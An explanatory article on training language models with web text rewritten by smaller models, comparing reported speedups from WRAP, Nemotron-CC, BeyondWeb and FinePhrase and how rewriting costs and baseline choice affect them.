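# Pretraining speedups from web text rephrased by language models

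## How web text is rephrased and how a speedup is measured

In rephrasing, one language model rewrites web documents in another style while keeping their content, and a second model trains on the result, usually together with the originals. Since 2024, several groups have reported that the second model learns faster, or needs less web text, than a model trained on the unmodified pages. The best-known results are WRAP, from Apple and Carnegie Mellon University (about 3x faster), Nemotron-CC, from NVIDIA (a larger usable dataset at comparable quality), and BeyondWeb, from DatologyAI (up to 7.7x faster).

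Pretraining is the first and longest stage in building a language model. The model works through a large body of text and learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). One full pass over the dataset is an epoch. Researchers track progress with the validation loss, which is the model's average prediction error on text held back from training. Perplexity is the exponential of this loss, and lower is better for both.

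### Why rewrite web text at all

Much of the text on the web is poor training material. *Rephrasing the Web* (Maini, Seto and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced WRAP, quotes a passage that runs together a sales offer on Chrysler cars, a note about faulty transmissions and an advertisement for wheel rims. The passage comes from C4, a widely used collection of web pages that had already been cleaned.

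High-quality web text is in short supply. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) points out that the filters behind two leading open datasets, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, discard around 90% of their source web text. This leaves about 1 trillion unique real tokens (written by people, with duplicates removed) in DCLM and 0.2 trillion in FineWeb-Edu, whereas Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on 15 trillion tokens. Repeating the same text brings diminishing returns after about four epochs. The shortage is also growing. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while the computation spent on pretraining grows fourfold.

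Web text also rarely takes the form of a conversation, though people mostly use language models by asking them things. In *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025), the DatologyAI team used GPT-4o to label 10,000 random samples from RedPajama, a lightly curated web dataset, and estimated that under 2.7% were conversational.

### The pipeline

Rephrasing begins with choosing source documents. Su and colleagues scored every page with three quality classifiers, then rewrote the pages at the two ends of the range. They rewrote poor pages to remove noise and errors, and good pages to get more text that covers facts worth learning in new wording. They lacked the time and computing resources to rewrite the middle of the range. In a recent German example, *From Data to Device* (2026), the developers of a small model for phones rephrased 83.9 billion tokens of web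 text with low scores for educational value into 73.3 billion tokens. Models trained only on this rewritten text did about as well as models trained on web text with higher scores.

The next step is to split the text into passages, because rephrasers drop detail when the input is long. Maini and colleagues found that rephrasing passages of more than 300 tokens often lost information, so they set that as the limit. Su and colleagues split the text at line breaks and varied the limit by task, from 512 tokens for encyclopedic prose to 2,000 for a condensed version, counting the prompt.

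Each passage then goes to the rephraser with an instruction that sets the style. WRAP used four styles: language for toddlers, language for scholars, question and answer, and prose like Wikipedia's. For the Wikipedia style, WRAP asked for "a diverse paraphrase of the same in high quality English language", and NVIDIA reused that prompt for its low-quality pages. Later projects added summaries, lists of facts and more structured formats. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts that turn a page into a table, a tutorial, a list of frequently asked questions or a worked math problem.

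An invented example shows what changes. Suppose the source passage is this:

> ok so the footbridge at Elder Mill is FINALLY open again!! shut since march bc of the flood, council says repairs came to £40k. no riding bikes on it tho, u have to walk them over. share if u use it!!

In encyclopedic prose it might become:

> The footbridge at Elder Mill has reopened after repairs that cost the council £40,000. It had closed in March because of a flood. Cyclists must walk their bicycles across.

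And as questions and answers:

> Why did the footbridge at Elder Mill close in March? It closed because of a flood. How much did the repairs cost? They cost £40,000, according to the council. Is cycling allowed on the bridge? No, cyclists must walk their bicycles across.

Both rephrased versions preserve nearly all the facts. The source cites the council for the cost but doesn't identify who paid, while the encyclopedic version states that the council paid. Errors this small are easy to make and hard to detect automatically.

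The NVIDIA team cleaned the rephrased text by deleting openings such as "Here is a paraphrased version:", stray formatting marks, unfinished outputs and anything under 50 tokens. None of these rules checks the facts in the output against the source, and a rephraser can add facts that the source lacks. One of WRAP's published samples starts from a turkey burger recipe that breaks off once the spices are in the meat. The rewrite adds cooking times, about five minutes a side in the skillet and two to three more under the broiler. Maini and colleagues checked meaning by comparing numerical representations of 1,000 original passages with those of their rewrites, and found them close, but a check like that would probably miss an invented cooking time.

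The rephrased text is then mixed with real text, and the mixing ratio is the share of training tokens that is rephrased. WRAP set it at one half, on the reasoning that a model also has to cope with typos and untidy writing, which rephrased text lacks. DatologyAI used 40% in its main comparisons with other synthetic datasets. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) searched over many ratios and settled on roughly 30%.

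A student model then trains from scratch on the mixture, as in ordinary pretraining, and the experimenters train a baseline model of the same size on other data for comparison. The students are small by current standards. The largest in WRAP has 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and those in the main Nemotron-CC and BeyondWeb experiments have 8 billion.

### Rephrasing and writing from scratch

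Language models can also write training text without a source document. Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on synthetic textbooks written this way. The open dataset Cosmopedia consists of textbooks, blog posts and stories that Mixtral 8x7B wrote on a wide range of topics. In Kang and colleagues' version, the model received only keywords sampled from the web and wrote the rest of the "textbook" itself.

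A model that rephrases a web page takes its facts from the page, so it only has to read and write well, and a small model is enough. Maini and colleagues used one with 7 billion parameters, and Niklaus and colleagues built their final dataset with one of 1.7 billion. A model that writes text from scratch has to supply the facts itself, so it needs a great deal of factual knowledge, and any gaps or errors in that knowledge pass into the dataset.

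Rephrasing web text has mostly worked better than having a model write new text from prompts, as was done for Cosmopedia. When Niklaus and colleagues trained identical models on existing datasets, Cosmopedia scored 10.3 on their benchmark average, against 13.5 for the rephrased part of Nemotron-CC and 13.8 for DCLM, which is plain filtered web text. The DatologyAI team found that simply prompting an 8-billion-parameter model to summarize web pages produced data almost as good as Cosmopedia (46.7% against 47.1% average accuracy).

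The line between rephrasing and writing from scratch is less clear than the definitions suggest. A rephraser that adds its own cooking times is writing from scratch for a sentence or two. This affects how to interpret a speedup, because any knowledge the student gains from the rephraser took earlier text and computation to acquire. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) limited their students to 200 million real tokens, but their rephraser, Llama 3.1 8B, had been trained on 15 trillion. They argue that the gains do not come purely from the stronger model's knowledge, but acknowledge that they did not train a rephraser on the students' own data.

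### Three measures, three numbers

"Faster" can mean at least three things here:

- **Token speedup** is the number of tokens a baseline run needs to reach a given score, divided by the number the new run needs.
- **Net speedup** is the saving in computation that remains once the cost of rewriting is added to the new run.
- **Data efficiency** is how many times more unique real tokens the baseline would need to match the new method.

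In an invented experiment, the baseline reaches some score after 300 billion tokens of web text, none of them repeated. The new run reaches the same score after 100 billion tokens, of which 50 billion are real and 50 billion are rephrasings of those same pages. The token speedup is 300/100, or 3x. If the rewriting took as much computation as training the student on another 80 billion tokens, the new run used the equivalent of 180 billion tokens in total, and the net speedup is 300/180, or about 1.7x. If the rewriting had taken the equivalent of 250 billion tokens, the net speedup would be below 1, and rephrasing would have used more computation than it saved, at least for a single student. Data efficiency is 300/50, or 6x, however much computation the rewriting took.

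The same experiment therefore gives three correct figures, 3x, 1.7x and 6x. The 1.7x figure is more relevant to a lab that is short of computing power, and the 6x figure to one that is short of text. The headline figures for WRAP and BeyondWeb are token speedups, which don't count the rewriting.

Some published data-efficiency figures don't account for computation, so they don't measure net speedup. In their 2026 experiments, Kim and colleagues generated up to 32 rephrasings of each document, or about 3.7 billion generated tokens for 200 million real ones, and reported a data efficiency of 1.48x. They deliberately ignored computation because they wanted to know how far a fixed stock of text can go when computing power is plentiful.

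### Why small gains become large multiples

Validation loss falls more and more slowly as training data grows. A common formula for this is

L(D) = E + B/D^b

where D is the number of training tokens, E is a floor that no amount of data removes, and B/D^b is the reducible part, which shrinks as D rises. B and b are constants that researchers fit to their own runs. Kang and colleagues fitted a curve of this form to 1-billion-parameter students with up to 100 billion tokens of data, and it predicted the loss at 200 billion with an average error of 0.41%.

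Suppose a new method cuts the reducible part by a fraction r at the same number of tokens. To match it, the baseline needs a larger number of tokens, D′, such that B/D′^b = (1 − r) · B/D^b. Solving for the ratio gives

D′/D = (1 − r)^(−1/b)

With b = 0.3, the exponent is about −3.3, so every proportional gain in loss is raised to more than the third power. A smaller b magnifies the gain further. Kim and colleagues found values of b between 0.23 and 0.24 in their 2025 work on small students.

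| Cut in the reducible loss | Equivalent increase in tokens, b = 0.3 | Equivalent increase in tokens, b = 0.235 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4x | 1.6x |
| 20% | 2.1x | 2.6x |
| 30% | 3.3x | 4.6x |

The 1.48x above comes from a real case in which rephrasing lowered the loss from 3.55 to 3.41, a drop of 4%. The fitted floor is around 1.9, so the reducible part of the loss fell by 8% to 9%, which the formula converts to a speedup of 1.44x to 1.49x. The conversion is valid, but a reader who sees "1.48 times the data" will probably picture something bigger than a 4% drop in loss.

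The speedup therefore depends on the baseline as well as the method. A single BeyondWeb run is 7.7x faster than RedPajama and 2.7x faster than the rephrased part of Nemotron-CC.

The measured speedup also depends on the test. WRAP's large gains in perplexity are on the Pile, a collection of text from many kinds of sources. On held-out text from C4, the WRAP models did slightly worse than models trained on C4 alone, so there was no speedup. Maini and colleagues consider that comparison unfair because the baseline trains only to match C4. Results also differ between benchmarks. When Niklaus and colleagues turned web pages into tables, the student scored 18.7 points higher than the DCLM baseline on SQuAD v2, a reading comprehension test, but lower on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

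The measured speedup also depends on where along the loss curve the datasets are compared. With b = 0.3, lowering the loss by 0.1 is equivalent to training on 1.2x the tokens when the reducible loss is 1.6, and 2.6x when it is 0.4. The speedup stays constant as training grows if both datasets have the same floor and the same b, but it keeps rising if the new dataset has a lower floor, and past some point the baseline can never reach the same loss. Kang and colleagues estimate that mixtures of real and rephrased text have a lower floor than raw web text, and their speedup of 5x to 10x applies to larger data budgets. They fitted their curves on at most 100 billion tokens and extrapolated to 8 trillion.

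After its first 10 billion tokens, a WRAP model had lower perplexity on the Pile than the C4 baseline had after 15 times as many. Maini and colleagues note that this suggests a 15x speedup, but they considered question-answering tests a more meaningful comparison, and the speedup they give in their abstract is about 3x.

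## What WRAP, Nemotron-CC and BeyondWeb reported

WRAP's 3x and 15x speedups come from the same experiments and differ only in the test used to measure them. For Nemotron-CC and BeyondWeb, the choice of source text and baseline affects the speedup at least as much.

| | WRAP (January 2024) | Nemotron-CC (December 2024) | BeyondWeb (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source text | C4 | Lowest- and highest-scoring pages of Common Crawl | A selected part of DCLM |
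| Rephraser | Mistral 7B | Mistral NeMo 12B | Not named |
| Largest student | 1.3 billion parameters | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| Training tokens for that student | 300 billion | 1 trillion and 15 trillion | 180 billion |
| Rephrased share | 50% | 30% of the full dataset | 40% |
| Main baseline | C4 | DCLM | RedPajama |
| Headline result | Token speedup of about 3x | Four times DCLM's unique real tokens at a similar score | Token speedup of 7.7x |

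### WRAP

Maini and colleagues took 85 billion tokens of C4, about half the dataset, and used Mistral 7B to rephrase them as questions and answers. Their main model trained for 300 billion tokens, half on the C4 text and half on the rephrased version, or about 1.8 passes over each. The C4 baselines were the same size and trained for the same number of tokens. They also trained models on RefinedWeb, a more strictly filtered web dataset, and tested TinyLlama, a public model of similar size that had trained on ten times as many tokens.

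All the models answered questions from 13 benchmarks zero-shot, meaning without worked examples in the prompt.

| Training data | Unique real tokens | General understanding (8 tasks) | Specialized knowledge (5 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of C4 | 85 billion | 47.4 | 43.1 |
| All of C4 | 170 billion | 47.3 | 43.5 |
| RefinedWeb | 320 billion | 47.5 | 44.3 |
| TinyLlama's data | 1 trillion | 47.4 | 45.6 |
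| WRAP | 85 billion | 49.4 | 45.5 |

Across all 13 tasks, WRAP averaged a little over two points more than C4. From such results, Maini and colleagues conclude that WRAP can produce an equivalent model with a third of the computation or a fifth of the data. They don't show how they calculated either figure, but their other results allow a rough check. A WRAP model trained for only 150 billion tokens, with 35 billion real tokens to draw on, averaged 48.4 and 45.0 on the two groups of tasks. It beat the model trained on all of C4 for 300 billion tokens, with half the training and about a fifth of the real text. This supports the claimed fivefold saving in data, and the token speedup on these tasks is more than 2x. The claimed threefold saving in computation leaves out the rewriting, which the team estimates took more GPU time than training the student.

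Any speedup multiple is unstable because the baselines' scores hardly change with more data. Doubling the amount of C4 changed the general average by 0.1 points, and TinyLlama did no better after 3 trillion training tokens. WRAP is more than ten times as fast as TinyLlama's data on the general tasks and about ten times as fast on the specialized ones. A two-point gain describes the result more reliably than a speedup of 3x, 5x or 10x.

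Most of that gain depends on the question-and-answer format. In the 150-billion-token runs, adding Wikipedia-style rephrasings to C4 raised the general average only from 46.2 to 46.7, and lowered the specialized average from 42.4 to 40.8. The benchmarks consist largely of questions, so a model trained on billions of tokens of questions and answers has already been trained on the format of the test. Maini and colleagues list similarity to the style of the evaluation among the causes of the gain. They also ran six benchmarks with worked examples in the prompt, which lets every model pick up the format. The WRAP model scored 37.2 there and the C4 model scored 35.5, but Falcon-1.3B, a public model trained on RefinedWeb, scored 37.1.

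Maini and colleagues state that rephrased data can't give a student new knowledge and can only help it learn faster. This fits poorly with their largest gain over the half-C4 baseline, which was on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. WRAP scored 40.6 on it and the baseline scored 34.1. They suggest that the rephraser corrects misconceptions as it rewrites, which would mean that some of its knowledge reaches the student. Without TruthfulQA, the gain on the general tasks falls from 2.0 points to 1.4.

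The original WRAP preprint gives the perplexity improvement on the Pile as more than 10% in its abstract but 50% in its body. Maini and colleagues corrected the abstract to more than 50% in the version they published at the ACL conference in August 2024. Halving perplexity lowers the loss by 0.69, while a 10% cut lowers it by only 0.11. The 50% comes from averaging perplexities across different kinds of text, so the kinds that the models predict worst have the most weight. On ArXiv papers and Hacker News threads, perplexity fell to nearly a third of the baseline's, and a few drops of that size could account for much of the average improvement.

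*Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels* (Pieler, Bellagente and colleagues, 2024), from a separate group, replicated the C4 results and extended the method to other web text in English, German, Italian and Spanish.

### Nemotron-CC

NVIDIA wanted a dataset big enough for training runs of 15 trillion tokens, so its main result is the dataset's size, and it reported no speedup. Su and colleagues started from 99 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and produced 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 4.4 trillion are real and 1.9 trillion rephrased. They trained 8-billion-parameter models for 1 trillion tokens each, with 73% of the text coming from the dataset under test and the rest from a fixed mix of books, papers, code and other sources. The model trained on Nemotron-CC averaged 57.8 over ten tasks, and the one trained on DCLM averaged 57.0.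 On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, they scored 53.0 and 53.4 respectively. Nemotron-CC therefore has roughly four times as many unique real tokens as DCLM at about the same quality.

Rephrasing can't have produced this fourfold gain, because rephrased tokens don't count as real. The gain came from how NVIDIA extracted and filtered the original pages:

- **Extraction.** Web pages arrive as HTML, and a tool has to pull the readable text out of them. On a sample of 13 snapshots, switching from one common tool (Trafilatura) to another (jusText) yielded 28.6% more high-quality tokens.
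- **Rule-based filters.** These discard pages with suspicious features, such as too many symbols. They were also discarding 18% of the high-quality tokens, so NVIDIA stopped applying them to pages that its classifiers rated highly. Without the filters, the gain in high-quality tokens on the sample rose to 57.4%.
- **Classifiers.** For each page, NVIDIA kept the highest of its three classifiers' scores. Single classifiers had rated 9% to 14% of the text as high quality, and the combination rated 25% that way.

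NVIDIA also kept the pages that scored lower. The top two of its five quality levels contain 1.06 trillion tokens, about as many as DCLM's total of unique tokens. The other 3.3 trillion are of medium or low quality, and DCLM's stricter filter removes most text of that kind.

In a developer blog post, NVIDIA gives rephrasing more of the credit, writing that synthetic data "helps restore much of the content eliminated by filtering". The token counts don't support this. The rephraser turned 403 billion tokens of low-quality text into 336 billion, which recovers some pages that other pipelines would lose. But the remaining 1.5 trillion rephrased tokens came from 451 billion tokens of high-quality text, which a good filter would keep anyway. Some of those 1.5 trillion tokens are probably copied from the source, since the pipeline appends generated questions and answers to the passage they came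 from.

Rephrasing may still have helped the larger dataset match DCLM's scores despite containing weaker text. Su and colleagues could have settled this by training a student on the full dataset without the rephrased part, but they isolated rephrasing only on a smaller scale, with four students that each trained for 1 trillion tokens.

| Training mixture | Average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Includes low-quality pages, unchanged | 52.5 | 48.2 |
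| Same, with the low-quality pages rephrased | 54.0 | 47.1 |
| Mostly high-quality pages, eight copies of each | 55.8 | 53.4 |
| Same, with four of the eight copies replaced by rephrasings | 56.7 | 53.6 |

Rephrasing the low-quality pages added 1.5 points on average, with the biggest gains on science and common-sense questions, but MMLU fell by 1.1 points. Su and colleagues suspect that the rephraser introduced false information, but they didn't check its output for accuracy. They trained on each mixture only once, so the drop could also be due to chance.

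The gain from rephrasing high-quality pages was 0.9 points. The baseline repeated its best text eight times, well past the point of diminishing returns. The result therefore shows that rephrasing a good page works better than repeating it a fifth to eighth time, but not how rephrased text compares with an equal amount of new text of the same quality.

Both gains are smaller than the effect of choosing better pages. Going from the unchanged mixture with low-quality pages to the one dominated by high-quality pages added 3.3 points without any rephrasing. (The published averages in this test leave out one of the ten tasks, Winogrande. With it included, rephrasing adds 1.4 and 0.8 points, and better pages add 3.0.)

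Su and colleagues also released a smaller dataset for shorter runs, Nemotron-CC-HQ, with 0.6 trillion real tokens from the best pages and 0.5 trillion tokens of questions and answers. A student trained on it averaged 60.1 over the ten tasks, against 57.0 for DCLM, and scored 59.0 on MMLU, against 53.4. Real text probably accounts for much of this lead too. A student trained on real pages that the same three classifiers had picked from the 13-snapshot sample averaged 59.1 and scored 56.4 on MMLU. That is about two thirds of the lead on the average and half of it on MMLU, although the comparison is rough because the pages came from fewer snapshots.

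NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, of which 7.2 trillion were real and rephrased text from Nemotron-CC, and compared it with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which had trained on the same number of tokens. NVIDIA's model scored 70.3 on MMLU and Llama scored 65.3. Over all ten tasks, NVIDIA's model averaged 64.7 and Llama 64.2, though Llama did better on six of them. The run shows that the dataset is good enough for training at that scale, but the two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to measure the value of rephrasing.

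### BeyondWeb

For *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*, the DatologyAI team trained 8-billion-parameter students for 180 billion tokens on several datasets, and tested them on 14 benchmarks. The BeyondWeb student reached RedPajama's final score after 23.2 billion tokens, and the final score of Nemotron-CC's synthetic subset after 66.2 billion, which gives the two headline speedups:

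180 / 23.2 ≈ 7.7 and 180 / 66.2 ≈ 2.7

At the end of training, BeyondWeb averaged 63.7, the Nemotron-CC subset 61.1 and RedPajama 56.6. Every run that used synthetic data also drew 60% of its tokens from RedPajama, so only about 9 billion of those 23.2 billion tokens were BeyondWeb's own. The runs were short by current standards, since Meta trained its model of the same size on more than 80 times as many tokens.

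The lead over the Nemotron-CC subset was 7.6 points on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, and 5.7 on the harder of two sets of school science questions, but only 0.6 on MMLU.

The 7.7x speedup over RedPajama reflects both rewriting and better source text. BeyondWeb rephrased a high-quality selection of DCLM, a heavily filtered dataset, while it describes RedPajama as minimally curated. The closest thing to a test of rewriting alone is BeyondWeb's version of WRAP, which rephrased RedPajama pages as questions and answers. It averaged 58.4, a gain of 1.8 points over RedPajama, compared with 7.1 for BeyondWeb. The other 5.3 points came from some combination of better pages and better rewriting methods.

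A smaller experiment suggests that source quality is the lesser part. The team trained 1-billion-parameter students for 20 billion tokens, half of them always high-quality web text, and varied the other half:

| Other half of the training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Low-quality web text, unchanged | 45.6 |
| Low-quality web text, rephrased | 48.6 |
| The same high-quality web text, rephrased | 49.2 |
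| BeyondWeb | 50.4 |

Rephrasing poor pages added 3.0 points, and starting from good pages added another 0.6. Rephrasing good text that the student was already training on worked better than rephrasing new but weaker text. This is fair evidence that rephrasing contributes more than source selection, at least for a small student. However, both sources came from RedPajama, so the experiment doesn't measure how much BeyondWeb gained from using DCLM. The gain from rephrasing low-quality text was also larger than NVIDIA found, though NVIDIA trained a model eight times the size on 50 times as many tokens and changed a different share of the mixture.

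The DatologyAI team also argues that a variety of formats matters more as training gets longer. In its runs, the advantage of question-and-answer rephrasing over RedPajama appeared early and then leveled off, while BeyondWeb's advantage kept growing. The contrast was sharpest for the 1-billion-parameter students, which trained for 1 trillion tokens. By the end, the lead over RedPajama was 1.8 points for question-and-answer rephrasing, 3.6 for the Nemotron-CC subset and 6.7 for BeyondWeb.

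This ranking matches the variety of formats in each dataset, but the datasets also differ in source text, rephraser and prompts, any of which could explain it. Cosmopedia's gains also leveled off, which the team attributes partly to its uniform textbook style. But Cosmopedia has only 27 billion tokens, so the 1-trillion-token run must have repeated it about 15 times. In a more direct test, Maini and colleagues mixed question-and-answer and Wikipedia-style rephrasings and found a small improvement in perplexity but none on the benchmarks. Their runs lasted 150 billion tokens, which may be too short for the benefit to appear.

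Matching the format of the tests explains some of the gain from rephrasing, but probably not most of it. The DatologyAI team raised the share of naturally occurring conversational text in RedPajama from under 4% to 50%, without any rephrasing. Accuracy rose from 43.2% to 44.1%, and a 20% share was enough for nearly all the improvement.

Outside researchers can't check BeyondWeb the way they can check WRAP and Nemotron-CC. Maini and colleagues printed their prompts for WRAP, and NVIDIA released Nemotron-CC's prompts, dataset, classifiers and a version of its code. DatologyAI describes BeyondWeb's methods only in general terms, such as converting pages to questions and answers or giving them a more instructional tone. It did not publish the prompts or name the model that did the rewriting for the main runs. The dataset was not available for free research use when DatologyAI announced it, according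 to The Decoder's *Reformulating web documents into synthetic data addresses the growing limits*.

DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Its blog post on the project, *BeyondWeb*, includes an invitation to prospective customers. One customer, the AI company Arcee, trained its Trinity Large model on 17 trillion tokens, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). DatologyAI says the dataset it prepared for Arcee's models included over 8 trillion synthetic tokens made by various kinds of rephrasing. This is good evidence that a developer finds the data worth paying for, but it is weak evidence about training speed, because nobody has published a matching run without the rephrased text.

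RedPajama is also an easy dataset to beat. One version is a 1.2-trillion-token imitation of the data behind Meta's first Llama models, and the other is a much larger release that the *RedPajama* paper describes as raw, unfiltered text. The BeyondWeb paper doesn't specify which one the team used. Even the more curated version was among the weakest of six public datasets in earlier experiments that DatologyAI's *Technical Deep-Dive* described in November 2024. The company had improved that version with filtering, selection and some rephrasing, then trained 2.7-billion-parameter models on the result. The speedup was again 7.7x over RedPajama, but 3.4x over DCLM.

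## Stronger baselines and the cost of rewriting

A large speedup over RedPajama doesn't show that rephrasing improves on the best filtered web text. Niklaus and colleagues, most of whom work at Hugging Face, ran the broadest public test of whether it does. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each, changing only the training text, and averaged each model's scores over 12 benchmarks.

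### Rephrased text against filtered text

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| FineWeb-HQ (web pages with high scores for educational value) | 11.82 |
| REWIRE (web pages rewritten by Llama 3.3 70B) | 13.49 |
| Rephrased part of Nemotron-CC | 13.54 |
| DCLM | 13.77 |
| FinePhrase tables, mixed with FineWeb-HQ | 17.18 |

Neither REWIRE nor the rephrased part of Nemotron-CC did better than DCLM. The comparison is probably unfair to them, because the students seem to have trained on each published dataset alone. Niklaus and colleagues describe mixing in real text only for the prompts they ran themselves. The Cosmopedia student also scored just 2.3 on TriviaQA, while the FineWeb-HQ student scored 11.6. Had half of its training data been FineWeb-HQ, the Cosmopedia student would surely have scored higher, since every format they tested both ways did better with real text mixed in.

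The team also ran eight older prompts itself, including five from NVIDIA and two modeled on BeyondWeb's strategies. Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, rephrased FineWeb-HQ pages, and the students trained on equal parts of the rewrites and the original dataset. Only NVIDIA's question-and-answer prompt beat DCLM, scoring 14.58. The others scored between 11.81 and 13.73.

All the text in these runs came from FineWeb-HQ, though, so the matched baseline is FineWeb-HQ alone, not DCLM. Seven of the eight prompts improved on that baseline, by 1.2 to 2.8 points, but rephrasing usually didn't help enough to overtake DCLM, the better corpus.

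It is less clear whether rephrasing improves DCLM, the better corpus. When the team rephrased DCLM pages as tutorials and mixed them with DCLM, the student scored 13.69, no better than a student trained on DCLM alone. The same prompt had raised the score by 2.5 points with FineWeb-HQ. This is the study's most direct test of whether rephrasing helps when the source is already strong, but it covers only one prompt and one small rephraser.

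FinePhrase, the dataset from this work, did much better. SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, wrote the dataset's 486 billion tokens by rephrasing FineWeb pages as tables, tutorials, question lists and math problems. Much of FinePhrase's lead comes from using SmolLM2 as the rephraser. Working from FineWeb-HQ pages, SmolLM2 averaged 16.55 across the four formats, while five other models of similar size averaged between 14.49 and 15.54.

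SmolLM2 won even though its math problems were less accurate than Qwen 3's. In SmolLM2's problems, 57% of the equations were correct, against 79% for Qwen 3, and 23% of its outputs contained no digits. Niklaus and colleagues credit the variety of SmolLM2's writing and its earlier training on rewriting tasks. In a sample of 10,000 outputs from each model, SmolLM2 used 1,897 different openings and Qwen 3 used 40.

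### Better data, or data shaped like the tests

Nearly half of FinePhrase's 3.4-point lead over DCLM comes from one benchmark, SQuAD v2. Turning pages into tables raised the score on that test by 18.7 points, which adds about 1.6 points to the 12-test average. The question-list format also raised scores on ARC, a set of school science questions, by 7.9 points. Common-sense scores were worse, falling from 9.3 to 7.7 on HellaSwag with tables, and all four formats trailed DCLM on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning.

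Niklaus and colleagues warn readers to separate "general pretraining data quality" from "benchmark-format alignment", but they don't measure how much each contributes. Their table prompt ends by asking for a question and answer about the table, so its output looks a lot like a SQuAD item. With Gemma as the rephraser, the three formats that include questions raised SQuAD scores by 5 to 11 points, while tutorials raised them by 3. With SmolLM2, however, the average gain was 17 points and tutorials gained about as much as the other formats, so questions in the training text can't fully explain the higher scores.

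Leaked test items are unlikely to explain the speedup. The team searched for ten-word overlaps with the benchmarks and found 735 affected documents per billion tokens of rephrased text, compared with 841 in the source pages. DCLM had 365, but the affected share was tiny in all three datasets.

### Counting the rewriting

None of these scores takes account of the computation spent on rewriting. By a standard approximation, running a model takes 2 operations per parameter for each token, and training takes 6, because the step that adjusts the parameters costs about twice as much as the prediction. A rephraser with G parameters that reads i tokens for every token it writes therefore spends 2G(1 + i) operations per token written. Training a student with S parameters on that token takes 6S. The ratio of the two is

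r = 2G(1 + i) / 6S

If a share m of the training tokens is rephrased, and the student sees each of those tokens once, rewriting multiplies the cost of the run by 1 + m·r. So

net speedup = token speedup / (1 + m·r)

The ratio r is 28/7.8, or about 3.6, for WRAP's 7-billion-parameter rephraser and 1.3-billion-parameter student when rewrites are as long as their sources (i = 1). At a mixing ratio of one half, a 3x token speedup shrinks to 3/2.8, or about 1.07x. The table gives the results for other sizes and for a 1.2x token speedup.

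| Rephraser | Student | r | Net speedup if token speedup is 3x | Net speedup if token speedup is 1.2x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 8 billion | 0.14 | 2.8x | 1.1x |
| 7 billion | 8 billion | 0.58 | 2.3x | 0.9x |
| 1.7 billion | 1.3 billion | 0.87 | 2.1x | 0.8x |
| 7 billion | 1.3 billion | 3.6 | 1.07x | 0.4x |
| 70 billion | 8 billion | 5.8 | 0.8x | 0.3x |

Rephrasing gives a smaller token speedup over a stronger baseline, and a small speedup saves little training compute to offset the compute used for rewriting. A developer who gains 1.2x over a strong corpus saves compute overall only if the rephraser is much smaller than the student.

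Reusing the rephrased text reduces the rewriting compute needed per training token. WRAP's main student saw each rephrased token about 1.8 times, which would raise the 1.07x figure to about 1.5x. A lab can also train many models on the same corpus, and if it trains ten, each accounts for a tenth of the rewriting compute. Maini and colleagues add that rewriting can run on single idle machines, whereas training needs a large cluster with fast connections.

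### What rewriting has cost in practice

Operation counts tend to understate how much chip time rewriting takes. A model writes one token at a time, and the chip can spend much of that time fetching the model's parameters from memory, whereas in training the model processes many tokens at once. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, use the same count as above and acknowledge that it assumes memory speed is not the bottleneck. This assumption often holds when the model rewrites short texts in large batches.

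The formula underestimates how much GPU time WRAP spent on writing a token relative to training on one. Maini and colleagues generated 3 million tokens an hour on each GPU, and put the total for 85 billion tokens at about 25,000 GPU-hours. They put training at about 6,000 GPU-hours, but their reported training speed of half a million tokens a second on 64 GPUs implies 10,700. At the reported speeds, generating a token took about nine times as much GPU time as training on one, compared with 3.6 times under the formula.

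Even if the C4 baseline needed three times as much training to match WRAP, it would take 32,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 36,000 for WRAP including the rewriting. WRAP therefore saved no compute for a single small student. Maini and colleagues concede that rewriting takes a lot of compute, but point out that a rephraser with 1.8 billion parameters runs three times as fast. Using it would cut WRAP's total to about 19,000 GPU-hours, for a net speedup of 1.7x.

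Costs have since spread over a wide range:

| Dataset | Rephraser | Tokens written | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRAP | Mistral 7B | 85 billion | 25,000 (A100) |
| REWIRE | Llama 3.3 70B | 400 billion | 352,000 (H100) |
| FinePhrase | SmolLM2 1.7B | 486 billion | 14,700 (H100) |

WRAP's figure isn't directly comparable with the others because the H100 is faster than the A100. FinePhrase used about a thirtieth as much GPU time per token as REWIRE, mostly because its rephraser is 41 times smaller.

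### How small a rephraser can be

Each group that varied the size of the rephraser found that bigger models soon stop helping, though the groups found different limits. Maini and colleagues trained 345-million-parameter student models on text from four rephrasers. Rewrites by Qwen 1.8B and Mistral 7B led to lower perplexity than rewrites by Vicuna 13B. Rewrites by a much smaller fine-tuned T5-base did clearly worse but still beat C4 alone. The DatologyAI team saw the gains level off with rephrasers of around 3 billion parameters, and Kang and colleagues found no benefit above 8 billion.

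Niklaus and colleagues found that using a larger rewriting model stopped improving results at about 1 billion parameters. For a student with 6.2 billion parameters, moving from a 270-million-parameter Gemma rewriter to the 1-billion version raised the average score from 14.39 to 16.85, and with the 27-billion version the average was 16.69. The exception was REWIRE's prompt, which tells the model to plan before it rewrites. With that prompt, results improved up to 4 billion parameters.

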